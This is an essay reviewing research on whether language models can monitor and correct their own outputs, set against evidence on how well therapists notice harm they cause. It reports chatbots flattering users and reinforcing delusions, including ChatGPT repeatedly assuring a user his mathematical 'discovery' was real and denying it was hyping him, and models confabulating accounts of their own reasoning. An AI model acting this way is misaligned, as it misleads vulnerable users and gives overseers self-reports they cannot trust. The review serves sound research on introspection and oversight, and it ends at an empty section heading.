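# Can Language Models Monitor and Revise Their Own Outputs? Introspection, Self-Correction and Executive Function

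## The claim about therapists and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude let people exchange messages with such a model. Many people now bring them troubles they might otherwise take to a friend or a therapist. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of how common this use is, ranging from 2 to 24 per cent. Advice can do harm, so it matters whether the adviser can tell when it does. For a language model, this is a question of monitoring and revision. Monitoring means assessing one's own processing, output or effect on others, either while producing the output or afterwards. Revision means changing an output or a course of action because of that assessment.

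### The argument and the people who make it

A common argument holds that language models can neither monitor nor revise their own outputs. Its strongest version compares them with therapists. A good therapist attends to the client and to how the therapist's own words affect the client. If reassurance is making the client's anxiety worse, the therapist notices, stops reassuring and perhaps says so aloud. A language model, the argument goes, only produces one reply after another, and nothing in it checks whether those replies are doing harm. A chatbot could therefore sound like a therapist for hours while lacking the ability that makes a therapist safe.

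No single author seems to have originated this argument. Clinicians and researchers have published versions of it on quite different grounds, only some of which can be tested.

Daniel Katz, a clinical psychologist, gives the plainest version of the claim in *What ChatGPT Gets Wrong About Therapy* (Blog of the APA, 2026). He describes a client who compulsively asks ChatGPT whether he was right to leave his former partner. The chatbot always tells him that he was, and he feels better for a while before asking again. Katz instead names the pattern of reassurance-seeking and helps him tolerate the distress behind it. Katz is tracking a loop across many conversations, and the helper's own comforting answers are part of that loop.

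Therapists also claim to catch an impulse before it turns into speech. *AI vs. Human Therapy*, on the website of the New York practice NYC Psychological, gives an example. A client says that something "wasn't a big deal" while gripping the chair. The therapist feels an urge to smooth things over, holds it back, and tells the client about both the grip and the urge. The practice sells human therapy, and the scene is idealised, so it doesn't establish how often real therapists manage this. It does illustrate what critics think chatbots lack.

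The psychodynamic psychotherapist Moya Sarner (2026) argues that chatbots lack something therapists offer because they have no feelings to recognise. Therapists go through long personal therapy to learn to recognise the emotions they would rather avoid, and they then offer that recognition to patients. In *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, Yirmiya and Fonagy (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the theory of mentalization, the capacity to understand people's actions, including one's own, through the mental states behind them. When a therapist misreads a client, they write, the two can acknowledge the rupture and repair it, and the repair builds trust. In their view, a chatbot's misreading is only a "mechanistic error", because no mind has failed to understand another.

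The claim about therapists combines a claim about what a system can do with one about what it is. Transcripts and experiments can test whether a system can register that a reply went wrong, admit it, and act differently, but no transcript will settle whether there is a mind behind an apology. If a model could register harm by some means other than feeling, Sarner's objection that it does not care would still stand, but the practical gap between the model and a therapist would be smaller than she supposes.

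Some researchers attribute the deficit to a missing mechanism instead. In *Automatic minds*, Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025) compare language models with people under hypnosis, using a two-part account of human control from the psychologists Norman and Shallice. In that account, an automatic process called contention scheduling selects which practised routine runs next, and a supervisory system overrides the routines when the situation is new or the habitual response is wrong. Hypnosis weakens the supervisory system and leaves the routines running. They argue that language models have contention scheduling but no supervisory system apart from whatever direction the user's prompt supplies, so content filters and human overseers must act "like a therapist" for the model.

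Yet the same paper says that models do monitor themselves to some extent, though unreliably, and describes the problem as more a lack of dependable control than a complete absence. That is a much weaker thesis than the one about the missing supervisor. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, also argue from the models' design, and cite their failures on a classic laboratory test of attention as support. The abstract of the version published in 2026, which Neuroscience News reproduces, says more carefully that models lack an "explicit architecture" for executive control. A system without a dedicated part for executive control could still exercise it, well or badly, by other means.

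The word "architecture" is sometimes applied to limits that come from training. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues write in *The Rise of “AI Psychosis”* that therapy requires challenging clients in ways that language models "architecturally cannot", at least as currently designed. But part of their explanation is that developers reward models during training for agreeable replies, and developers could reward something else without changing the architecture.

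### The opposing view

People on the other side say that models already sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a review by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), reports that prompting a model to reflect on its work can improve its performance on reasoning problems, and that models built for reasoning often show reflective behaviour that is associated with greater accuracy. The review also cites work in which flawed reflection reinforced an error, and studies that found models' confidence judgments far from effective. It leaves open whether models have the real ability or only imitate it.

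Evidence against the "no executive control" claim comes from vision language models, a related kind of system that processes both images and text. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 of these models on 4,410 tasks with competing sources of information and reports that more computation helped them resolve the conflicts. If the models had a fixed lack of executive control, we would not expect more computation to help.

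*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt what they do. A coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and rewrites the faulty line fits the definition. This is a good but incomplete reply to the therapist argument. The agent gets an error message when its program fails, but Katz's client responded with relief, which looks like success. The therapist's skill lies largely in spotting harm even when the client is grateful, and a model's ability to fix code does not show that it has this skill.

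### How a model writes a reply

Both sides appeal to how models generate text. A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far and computes, in a single pass through its layers, a probability for every token that could come next. This probability is written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred passes.

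The model's learned parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation. Continuity comes from the context, which is all the text the model can draw on for its next output. When a user sends a new message, the software supplies it along with the earlier messages, including the model's own replies. Dohnány and colleagues also mention standing instructions from the developer or user and, in some products, stored memories from past conversations.

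So a bad reply becomes part of the input for everything the model writes next. The model therefore has the raw material for self-correction, but the bad reply also influences the next one. Jutla and colleagues think chatbots amplify delusions in this way, when a user's mistaken assertion enters the context and the model returns it in a more detailed and persuasive form.

Dohnány and colleagues demonstrated the loop with 300 simulated conversations, in which one copy of the model GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played the chatbot. Paranoia in either side's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message. Because no human took part and the researchers had told the chatbot copies which personas to adopt, some of them paranoia-reinforcing, the simulation is much stronger evidence about how context steers a model than about what happens to people.

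Some models write a reasoning trace before they answer, which is working text that may be far longer than the answer itself. The model produces the trace token by token, as it does all its text, but can use it to draft a claim, contradict it and try again before the user receives an answer. Riva and colleagues object that every step in such a trace is still pattern matching. They may be right, but that doesn't settle whether a later step can catch a mistake in an earlier one, which is what matters for self-correction.

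### Monitoring, control and executive function

The psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) described self-checking as an exchange between two levels of thinking. A person does a task at the object level and keeps track of how it is going at the meta-level. Nelson and Narens used "monitoring" for the flow of information up to the meta-level and "control" for the flow of instructions back down. Monitoring and control together make up metacognition.

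*Metacognitive aspects of memory* (2007) illustrates the scheme with a student preparing for an exam. At the object level, she reads the chapter, connects it with what she already knows and tries to memorise it. Realising that she has not absorbed the last page is monitoring, and going back to reread it is control. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science relates the scheme to an older idea about feedback, in which a system tests its present state against the desired one, acts on any discrepancy, then tests again.

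A system can detect a problem and still fail to correct it. Riva and colleagues report that highly hypnotisable people sometimes show increased activity in a brain region that detects conflict, yet fail to exert control over their behaviour. A model could similarly assess its last reply correctly and then fail to change its next one.

Executive function is the set of abilities that direct thought toward a goal. It is related to metacognition, and people often confuse the two. *Cognitive Fluency in L2*, a study of second-language speech, gives the usual division, which comes from the psychologist Miyake: updating the information held in mind, inhibiting distractions, and switching between sets of rules. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes the underlying contrast between habitual responses shaped by practice and controlled responses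 that override them when the context requires it.

The therapist uses monitoring to notice the urge to soothe and inhibition to hold it back. The two usually work together, but a person can suppress a habit without any insight into it, and most people can describe a bad habit they have never managed to break. A model's poor score on a test of inhibition is therefore evidence of weak executive function, and only indirect evidence that the model monitors itself poorly.

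### An invented exchange and three questions

Suppose Tom tells a chatbot that he wants to cash in his pension and open a board-game café. The chatbot calls the plan brave and offers to draft his resignation letter. Tom is delighted, and the chatbot's praise grows warmer over the next few messages. Then he mentions that he hasn't told his wife and has barely slept since Sunday. The chatbot replies, "Before we do the letter, I should say that I've been cheering this on without asking what you would live on if it failed."

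At least three different mechanisms could have produced the sentence in which the model appears to do what critics say it cannot, and the transcript would look the same in each case.

The model may only have reread its own text. The word "brave" is in the context, and any competent reader could see that nobody had asked about money. A different model, given the same transcript, might have made the same remark.

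Or the model may have had some access to its internal states. While it processes text, a model computes large sets of numbers at each layer, called activations, and some of these might contain information, for example about flattery, that is not in the visible words. A report based on such a state, rather than on an inference from the transcript, would be introspection, which has stricter criteria. Without that access, a confident statement such as "I was trying to please you" would be confabulation, a plausible account of one's own reasons that is not based on them.

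The cue to change course may also have come from another system. van Duijn and colleagues separate the model from the "harness", the code that surrounds it, builds its prompts and manages its tools. That code can run a second program that scans the conversation and adds a warning to the context. The product as a whole would then deserve credit for catching the problem. Dohnány and colleagues point out that filters target overtly harmful output, such as open talk of suicide, and are fairly insensitive to the slow amplification of a belief, so they would probably not flag the conversation about Tom's café.

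Tom himself may not care which mechanism it was. He needs the answers to three more practical questions.

Someone could test whether the model can check itself by giving it the conversation and asking directly whether its replies had pushed Tom along. A sound answer would show that the model has this ability, but not whether it uses it when nobody asks.

It matters whether the model checks itself without being asked, because people in Tom's position seldom ask it to review encouragement they are enjoying. Asking may not be enough either. Jutla and colleagues describe Allan Brooks, a Canadian father who came to believe, over long conversations with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a world-altering mathematical formula. When he asked the chatbot whether it was just hyping him up, it told him "Not at all", and over the course of their exchanges it assured him more than fifty times that the discovery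 was real. The case cannot show whether the model was unable to assess its replies or had learned in training to favour the agreeable answer, and those two faults would need different remedies.

The check may not improve the replies that follow it. The chatbot might admit that it had been cheering Tom on and then, one message later, write the resignation letter with a joke about dice. It might also overcorrect. Dohnány and colleagues note that chatbots tend to reverse their positions too readily when a user challenges them. If Tom had costed the café carefully, talked it over with his wife and merely sounded irritable, suddenly abandoning good advice would also be a revision, but it would leave him worse off.

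## How well human therapists monitor their own influence

Research only partly supports the assumption behind the comparison with therapists, which is that a good therapist reliably notices the effect of their own words. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption and found that therapists who manage their own reactions well tend to get better results. But therapists as a group overrate their work, and without outside information they miss most of the clients who are getting worse.

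### Countertransference and its management

Countertransference is the therapist's reaction to a client, such as the urge to smooth things over when the client grips the chair. *Antisocial personality disorder and therapeutic pessimism* defines it to include unconscious as well as conscious reactions, and treats it as a basic part of all psychotherapy.

The psychologist Hayes devised a model that traces such a reaction from its source to its consequences, and *Exploring physicians' emotional reactions to suicidal patients* applies it to doctors. Suppose a therapist grew up placating a short-tempered father. That history is the origin of the reaction. The trigger is a client who raises his voice, and the manifestation is the therapist starting to agree with whatever the client says. The effect may be that nobody challenges the behaviour that brought the client to therapy. The last element,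 management, is whatever helps the therapist control and use the reaction.

The reaction can be useful because the therapist may learn from it how the client's wife and colleagues feel around him. *Clinician Diagnostic Ratings and Countertransference Reactions Towards Grandiose and Vulnerable Narcissism* warns that a reaction the therapist never examines may lead to hostility, a breach of professional boundaries or the end of the therapy.

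Managing countertransference takes more than self-observation. *Antisocial personality disorder and therapeutic pessimism* lists five abilities it requires: self-insight, empathy, control of one's own anxiety, a stable sense of self and the ability to form a theory of what is happening with the client. Therapists develop these abilities in personal therapy, which Sarner stressed, and in supervision, where a more experienced clinician goes over their cases with them. Hill, Baumann and colleagues followed 23 trainees at a psychodynamic clinic for 12 to 42 months. The trainees got better at managing countertransference, and their clients came to rate the working relationship more highly. A study of this kind can't separate the effects of teaching from those of practice.

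The main evidence that managing countertransference matters comes from a 2018 meta-analysis by Hayes and colleagues. Across nine studies with 392 participants, better management was associated with better outcomes. The correlation was 0.39, which is fairly strong for psychotherapy research, though the plausible range ran from 0.17 to 0.60. Countertransference reactions themselves had a weaker link with worse outcomes, with a correlation of −0.16 across 14 studies. These correlations don't establish cause, since a client who is easy to work with may both improve faster and give the therapist less to manage. Management also includes empathy and calm, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of self-monitoring.

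One trial suggests that therapists' reports of their own feelings contain useful information. *Clinicians' Emotional Reactions toward Patients with Depressive Symptoms in Mood Disorders* describes how Dahl and colleagues randomly assigned 99 outpatients to a year of therapy with or without discussion of how the patient related to the therapist. Therapists rated their own feelings after every session. Where they reported feeling disengaged, even slightly, the discussions had worse long-term effects. However, a thesis on 18 therapists, *Why Are Some Therapists More Effective Than Others?*, found no relation between how reflective therapists said they were and how their clients fared. Eighteen therapists are too few to settle the matter, and rating oneself as reflective is also different from noticing boredom in a particular session.

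### Therapists' opinions of their own work

In *An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers*, Walfish, McAlister and colleagues (2012) mailed a survey to 500 American clinicians in private practice, including psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers, and 129 replied. The clinicians ranked their own skill against colleagues with similar credentials. On average, they placed themselves at the 80th percentile. A quarter put themselves at the 90th or above, and none put themselves below the 50th.

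The clinicians also believed, on average, that 77 per cent of their clients improved and fewer than 4 per cent got worse. Nearly half said that none of their clients got worse. Walfish and colleagues compared these figures with records of about 6,000 patients in routine care, of whom roughly a third improved and 8 per cent deteriorated. This comparison is weaker than the one with colleagues, because nobody measured the outcomes of the respondents' own clients, and patients in routine care often leave after a few sessions. The low response rate is also a problem, because confident therapists may have been more likely to reply. Still, the rankings could all be correct only if no therapist from the lower half of any profession had answered.

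Decades earlier, engineers at General Electric had rated themselves much the same way, at the 78th percentile on average, so therapists seem to share an ordinary human bias that their training does not remove. *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience* reports that recent comparisons have generally found that experienced clinicians get no better outcomes than trainees. Lambert and Lo Coco (2013), in *Simple Methods for Enhancing Patient Outcome in Routine Care*, suggest that this is probably because the effects of what a therapist does are often delayed and hard to see, and so hard to learn from.

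Some self-doubt may help therapists do their job. An article published by BACP, the British professional body for counsellors, describes research in which clients improved most with therapists who liked themselves as people but doubted themselves as therapists.

### Clients who get worse

Therapists who overrate their work in general might still notice when a particular client is getting worse. Hannan and colleagues tested this in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), using the Outcome Questionnaire-45, on which clients rate 45 statements about their mood, relationships and daily life. Scores run from 0 to 180, higher scores mean more distress, and researchers count a rise of 14 points as a reliable worsening.

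*Presidential address* (Lambert, 2007) describes a study in which 40 therapists, half of them trainees, recorded after each session for three weeks whether they expected the client to leave therapy worse off than at the start, and whether the client was already worse that day. The therapists knew the study's questionnaire, and the researchers had told them that about 8 per cent of clients would probably deteriorate. The therapists predicted that three of the 550 clients would get worse. Forty did, including only one of those three. Predicting that no client would get worse would have produced 40 errors, one fewer than the therapists made.

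The therapists noticed more deterioration than their predictions suggest. They correctly judged 16 clients to be worse off at a particular session, but did not treat this as a sign of how the therapy would end.

According to Lambert, a statistical alarm based on clients' questionnaire scores caught 77 per cent of those who deteriorated, but it also gave many false alarms. The original abstract gives higher figures, 85 per cent by the third session and all of them by the end. The two sets of figures may refer to different people, since *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* mentions a further group of 492 clients in the same study. On either set, the alarm did far better than the therapists, but it had an advantage because, as Lambert acknowledges, the same questionnaire both predicted deterioration and defined it. Lambert also helped to develop the questionnaire.

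Noticing that a client is worse now is easier than forecasting how a therapy will end. *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2010) examined the easier task using therapists' notes from a large university counselling centre. The researchers selected 70 sessions at which the client's score was at least 14 points worse than at intake. Therapists had recorded any worsening in 15 of them (21 per cent). The researchers then looked at 41 cases that should have been hard to miss, in which the score had worsened by at least 30 points since the previous session. Therapists had recorded the decline in 13.

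A therapist might have noticed a client's decline but written about something else, and most of the notes did not mention the client's progress at all. But a therapist who sees a sharp decline has good reason to record it, and the omissions seem too common to be explained by careless note-taking alone.

Neither study measured a therapist's influence directly. Lambert and Lo Coco point out that some clients are already getting worse when they start therapy. When therapists do contribute to the harm, they say, the cause is usually the relationship, often some open or subtle rejection of the client. A therapist who hasn't noticed that a client is worse has little reason to ask whether they contributed to it. Hatfield and colleagues found 21 notes in the first group that mentioned worsening or gave the questionnaire score, but therapists had not recorded a discussion of the therapeutic relationship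 in any of them.

### Clients' ratings as an outside check

Routine outcome monitoring is meant to fill this gap. Clients complete a short questionnaire throughout treatment, and the therapist receives the results, so that client and therapist can change course if things are going badly. This is a feedback loop like the one Nelson and Narens described, except that some of the monitoring takes place outside the therapist's head.

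Lambert's version compares each client with earlier ones. His team sorted the records of 11,492 patients into 50 groups by how distressed they were at the start, then calculated the expected course of recovery for each group. If a client's score is far enough above the expected line, the therapist gets a yellow or red warning. The system gives many false alarms, since only about one in five of the clients it flags go on to deteriorate, but clients who never trigger a warning almost never deteriorate.

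Some versions add clinical support tools to help the therapist work out what has gone wrong. In Lambert's system, a flagged client fills in a second, 40-item questionnaire, and the first 11 items are about the relationship with the therapist. Those items are the closest any of these methods comes to measuring the therapist's own influence, and the client provides the information.

The early trials were encouraging. Lambert combined five of them, in which therapists either did or did not receive the ratings. Among the clients the system flagged, 20 per cent ended therapy worse off when their therapist received no feedback, compared with 15 per cent when the therapist got the warning and 8 per cent when the therapist also had the support tools.

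Later work by a wider range of researchers found smaller benefits. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) pooled 58 studies with 21,699 patients. Feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 of a standard deviation, a small effect. Among patients who were not progressing as expected, the effect was 0.17 overall and 0.36 in studies that used support tools. On average, 5.4 per cent of patients deteriorated without feedback and 4.6 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

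Even the small benefit of feedback may be partly an artefact, because most of the trials judged patients' progress on the same questionnaire that patients and therapists had been following for weeks. Where researchers also used a separate measure, the effect fell to 0.08. The evidence that feedback works is therefore much weaker than the evidence that therapists need it.

Therapists don't always look at the ratings. In one Dutch trial that de Jong and colleagues describe, only half of the therapists actively used the reports, and only their patients benefited. A warning may also be of little use to a therapist who doesn't know how to respond to it. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that warnings without guidance can demoralise clinicians, and tentative evidence from a few studies of harm to patients with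 very severe disorders. But it also reports that therapists who received both warnings and support tools had lowered their expectations by the tenth session, while those without feedback stayed too optimistic throughout.

Questionnaires would not catch every kind of harm. Katz's reassurance-seeking client might well have reported a good week. Months of scores that never quite settled could have revealed the problem, but a person would still have had to notice that the reassurance was sustaining it.

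### Supervision and accountability

Supervision lets a second person review the therapist's work, though its effect on clients is hard to demonstrate. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions* describes a German trial in which trainees treating depression saw a supervisor after every fourth session. Some also received ratings of their skill from independent assessors. The ratings made them more competent, but their patients recovered no better than the other trainees' patients. Supervision is also limited when it relies on the therapist's own account, because therapists can't ask for help with a decline they haven't noticed.

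Outcome ratings can bring such a case to the supervisor's attention. In a trial that de Jong, Douglas and colleagues describe, therapists received warnings about patients at risk and training in how to use supervision to resolve the difficulties. Those patients did better than similar patients whose therapists received no warnings. The trial can't separate the benefit of the warnings from that of the help that followed.

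People who defend the comparison with therapists can fairly reply that therapists don't rely on self-assessment alone. They have training, answer to an employer or licensing board, and can seek help once a problem is discovered. When Hatfield and colleagues asked 36 practising psychologists what they do when a client gets worse, 20 mentioned a referral for medication, 12 said they would see the client more often, 10 would consult a colleague, and 7 would refer the client to someone else.

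Therapists may not always do what they say they do. Only one of the 21 notes from the counselling centre included a consultation with a colleague about the case, although those notes came from different therapists in a different setting. Even so, a therapist who learns that a client is in trouble has the means and the duty to act, and the client knows whom to hold responsible.

The evidence suggests that human therapists set a lower standard than proponents of the therapist argument suppose. If a language model judged its effect on a user badly without outside checks, that alone would not distinguish it from many competent therapists. A fair comparison would set a therapist with a supervisor and regular client ratings against a chatbot with whatever outside checks its developer provides.

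## Whether a language model's design allows self-monitoring

Critics doubt that language models can monitor themselves, because of how the models work. No one raises this doubt about the human brain, even though therapists often miss the harm they do. If the critics are right, better training would not help, and tests of what models actually do would hardly matter.

### The case that nothing in the model does the checking

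Some parts of the brain seem to specialise in the work of Nelson and Narens's meta-level. In *Predictive metacognition*, Luo and Jho (2026) point to regions at the front of the brain where damage impairs people's judgement of their own performance but leaves the performance largely intact. A language model is a stack of similar layers, with no obvious counterpart to these regions. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), which proposes criteria for judging AI agents, also calls for a separate level above the agent's working loop, with a monitor that tracks progress and a controller that intervenes when the monitor signals a problem.

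Luo and Jho think the way models write is an even deeper problem. Since a model never returns to a token it has written, they conclude that it cannot review an answer as a whole or detect a contradiction between its beginning and end.

Training is another reason for doubt. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their own thoughts, so a model can learn to imitate self-reports without learning to make accurate ones. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it had written it. Gemini's account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do.

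The elephant poem is a good reason to distrust models' descriptions of themselves. It doesn't rule out internal checking, because a system can check its work and still describe the process badly.

The missing controller is weaker evidence than it looks. Luo and Jho themselves draw on a theory that human confidence arises from the same neural computations that do the task, not from a separate system. Their remedy is also telling. They took two small existing models and trained them further on 4,000 examples, so that each would rate its confidence in its answers. The training minimised a combined error:

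L = L_text + α · L_meta, where L_meta = −[y log ĉ + (1 − y) log(1 − ĉ)]

L_text is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong token, and α sets how much the self-assessment counts. ĉ is the model's confidence, between 0 and 1, and y is 1 if the whole answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A model that is 90 per cent confident receives a penalty of about 0.1 when it is right and 2.3 when it is wrong. On a standard measure, the error in the two models' confidence ratings fell by 12 and 17 per cent. The gain is modest, but Luo and Jho achieved it by changing what the models were trained to do, which suggests that the original error came at least partly from the training.

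### What the model can read about its own processing

A single pass through a language model leaves some room for checking. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which the model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to it, so layer 40 can respond to what layer 20 computed. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, found a small set of internal representations that many later computations draw on within one pass. Some of them looked like reactions to the model's own behaviour. When researchers inserted text into the model's reply as if the model had written it (a prefill), and the text went against the model's preferences, a representation of the word "but" became active. This suggests that one part of the computation can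 react to another before the model outputs a word, though such a reaction falls far short of realising that a reply is harming someone.

The model can also reach back to earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention. Suppose a model is partway through its reply to Tom, the man who wants to swap his pension for a board-game café. At each layer, the model computes a query for the current token, which represents what to look for, and compares it with a key for every earlier token. The closer the match, the more weight that token gets. The layer then takes in a weighted sum of what the earlier tokens have to offer, called their values:

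Σ aⱼvⱼ, with each weight aⱼ proportional to exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here q is the query, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, d is the dimension of the query, and the weights add up to one. The model computes the keys and values at layer 30 from the output of the first 29 layers at that token, so they can carry information that never appeared in the text.

The software normally stores these keys and values to avoid recomputing them. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that later tokens never alter the results at earlier ones, and that the stored keys and values, together with the next token, are enough to continue the computation. The model can therefore use its earlier processing but cannot change it.

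This also bears on Comșa and Shanahan's worry that each turn of a conversation could count as a new instance of the model reading a transcript, and that any other model could take over the transcript and continue as if it had written it. Another model could continue from the same words, but it would not compute the same internal results. The original model, given the same preceding text, computes essentially the same internal results when it rereads a reply as when it wrote it.

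Models seem to use this route at least sometimes. *Latent Introspection* (2026) altered a model's internal state while it processed one message and removed the alteration before the next, but still found signs that the model had detected it. Those signs must have come from the stored results. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traced similar reports to a few attention heads, the units that look up stored results.

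*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) raises a more careful objection, which the arguments above don't answer. It concerns the direction in which information can travel. Layer 30 can use what the first 29 layers computed at an earlier token, but nothing computed only at layer 30 or above. If each new conclusion depends on the previous one, it has to form at a higher layer, and eventually the model runs out of layers. Tracking how a person's mood shifts over a long conversation could require such a chain of conclusions.

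The limit has exceptions. Some chains of updates can be computed in a single step, as when someone adds up a column of figures at once instead of keeping a running total. For some other tracking problems, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length, so doubling the length adds about one layer. These proofs show that a solution exists, but training may not find it.

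Mozer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story about Fred, who takes a day off work, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether he should wear boots or sandals, and it gave sensible advice about river banks. When they then asked whether he would find a cash machine there, it answered that this was highly likely, without noting that it had switched from a river bank to a financial one. They suggest that a model may resolve the meaning of "bank" only in its deeper layers, so the word is ambiguous again in the early layers when the model processes the next question.

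The advice about river banks was still in the context, in plain words, when the model contradicted it. Mozer and colleagues also say that newer models make this mistake much less often. The design seems to make consistency harder but not impossible.

A model can get around this limit by writing its conclusions down, because the written words enter at the first layer and every layer can then use them. A reasoning trace does this before the user gets an answer. Mozer and colleagues call it a "cop out" for ordinary understanding, since people settle what "bank" means without deliberating. This objection matters less for the therapist argument, because a therapist who wonders whether reassurance has started to backfire may well have to deliberate too. Luo and Jho object that a model reasoning in steps cannot revise an earlier step. Like a therapist who has said something wrong, the model can't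 erase the step, but it can say that it was wrong and go on differently.

A written record helps only if the model uses it. Mozer and colleagues played a guessing game with a version of Gemini 3 that writes out its reasoning in a trace. In the trace, the model chose the number 42. When the user guessed 42, the model answered "lower", although the trace was still in its context. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that DeepSeek-R1, which also writes out its reasoning, could not tell how long its own traces were.

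The argument from design does not show that self-monitoring is impossible. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Long similarly concluded in 2023 that language models are not inherently incapable of introspection and that developers could train them for it. But the design does not guarantee that a model will access the information available to it or act on it. Agentic Cognitive Depth, which argues for a separate controller, acknowledges that models already have signals about their own reliability but often fail to use them when choosing what to do.

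### Competing definitions of introspection

Some researchers would accept all of this and still deny that models introspect. Much of their disagreement is about what "introspect" means, and it follows an older dispute about how people know their own minds. On inner-sense theories, a person has something like a scanner that perceives mental states. On higher-order theories, people know their minds through thoughts about other thoughts, such as the thought that one is angry. On inferential theories, people have no special route to their own states and work them out much as they work out other people's, from behaviour and circumstances.

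Comșa and Shanahan's definition is close to the inferential view. They count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Gemini's account of writing the elephant poem fails this test because it was most likely an imitation of human accounts of writing. Their example of success involves temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a high temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. The model has no direct access to the setting. Asked to write a sentence about elephants and then judge its own temperature, Gemini produced "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and correctly answered that the temperature was high. This report meets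 the definition because the temperature shaped the sentence, which in turn led to the answer.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this counts too much as introspection. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can now report accurately that he has a fever, and the fever caused the report, but he has not introspected. They propose instead that a process counts as introspection if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less. The process need not be very reliable in absolute terms.

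Song and colleagues then repeated the temperature task with four models from OpenAI and Google. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when told to write a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. They also judged their own temperature no better than they judged another model's. They were relying on the style of the sentence, which any reader could do.

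Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions:

- **Accuracy:** the description of the internal state must be true.
- **Grounding:** it must depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training data said so is accurate but not grounded.
- **Internality:** the influence must not pass through the model's own written output. This excludes the temperature example.
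- **Metacognitive representation:** the model must register the state as a state before reporting it. If an experimenter stimulates a model until it is bound to say "love", and it completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word, it has given in to an impulse without recognising one.

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, acknowledges that his experiments offer only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation. He tries to test for it by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, because answering "yes" takes a step beyond stating the thought itself.

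Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection, with the inner-sense and higher-order theories in mind. The first is privileged access, meaning that the model could not have produced its report from cues in its input alone. They argue that this is not enough, because everything a model does depends on its internal states, including tasks that nobody calls introspection, such as labelling a film review as hostile. They therefore also require second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations. They compare this to a "reflective" computer program, which can obtain a description of the values in its memory and act on that description, while an ordinary program only uses the values.

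### An alarm that is always right

Singh and colleagues use a very simple example to explain what the second condition adds. In concept injection, researchers add the activation pattern of a known concept to a running model to test whether the model can detect the change. Suppose an injection makes the activations at one layer unusually large, so that their norm (their overall size, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares) rises from its normal value of about 100 to 140. A programmer could then write a single rule that prints "my activations were altered" if the norm passes 120.

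The sentence would be right every time, and it would depend on the internal state it describes without any written text in between. Yet the rule contains nothing that stands for "my activations" or "altered". The programmer could have made it print "fish" using the same mechanism. Singh and colleagues compare it to a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Saying that the strip represents the temperature adds nothing unless some larger system uses it for that purpose.

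A model might have learned a rule like this one, and its reports alone would not reveal it. Researchers could look at cases where the cue is misleading. If an odd but untouched message pushed the norm to 130 and the model still reported tampering, it was tracking size, not tampering. Researchers could also check whether the signal responds to different kinds of disturbance, and whether the rest of the model uses it as information about its own processing, for instance by becoming more cautious. Singh and colleagues regard such signs as strong evidence but not proof.

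Zou and colleagues disagree with part of this. They argue that, by Lindsey's criteria, detecting an internal anomaly is a form of introspective access if the model's report of it is grounded and internal and does more than translate the disturbance directly into words.

Whether the alarm monitors anything depends on how monitoring is defined. The alarm carries information about the system's state, which can be useful even if the system doesn't understand the problem. But in Nelson and Narens's scheme, a signal is only half of a loop, and the other half is using that signal to control what the system does. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests built on that scheme, stresses that either half can occur alone. A system may detect a problem without correcting it, or hedge every answer without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. The sentence the alarm prints doesn't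 change what the program does next. If it made a model stop and recheck its work, the alarm would count as a monitor, however crude its inner workings.

### Noticing harm by reading the conversation

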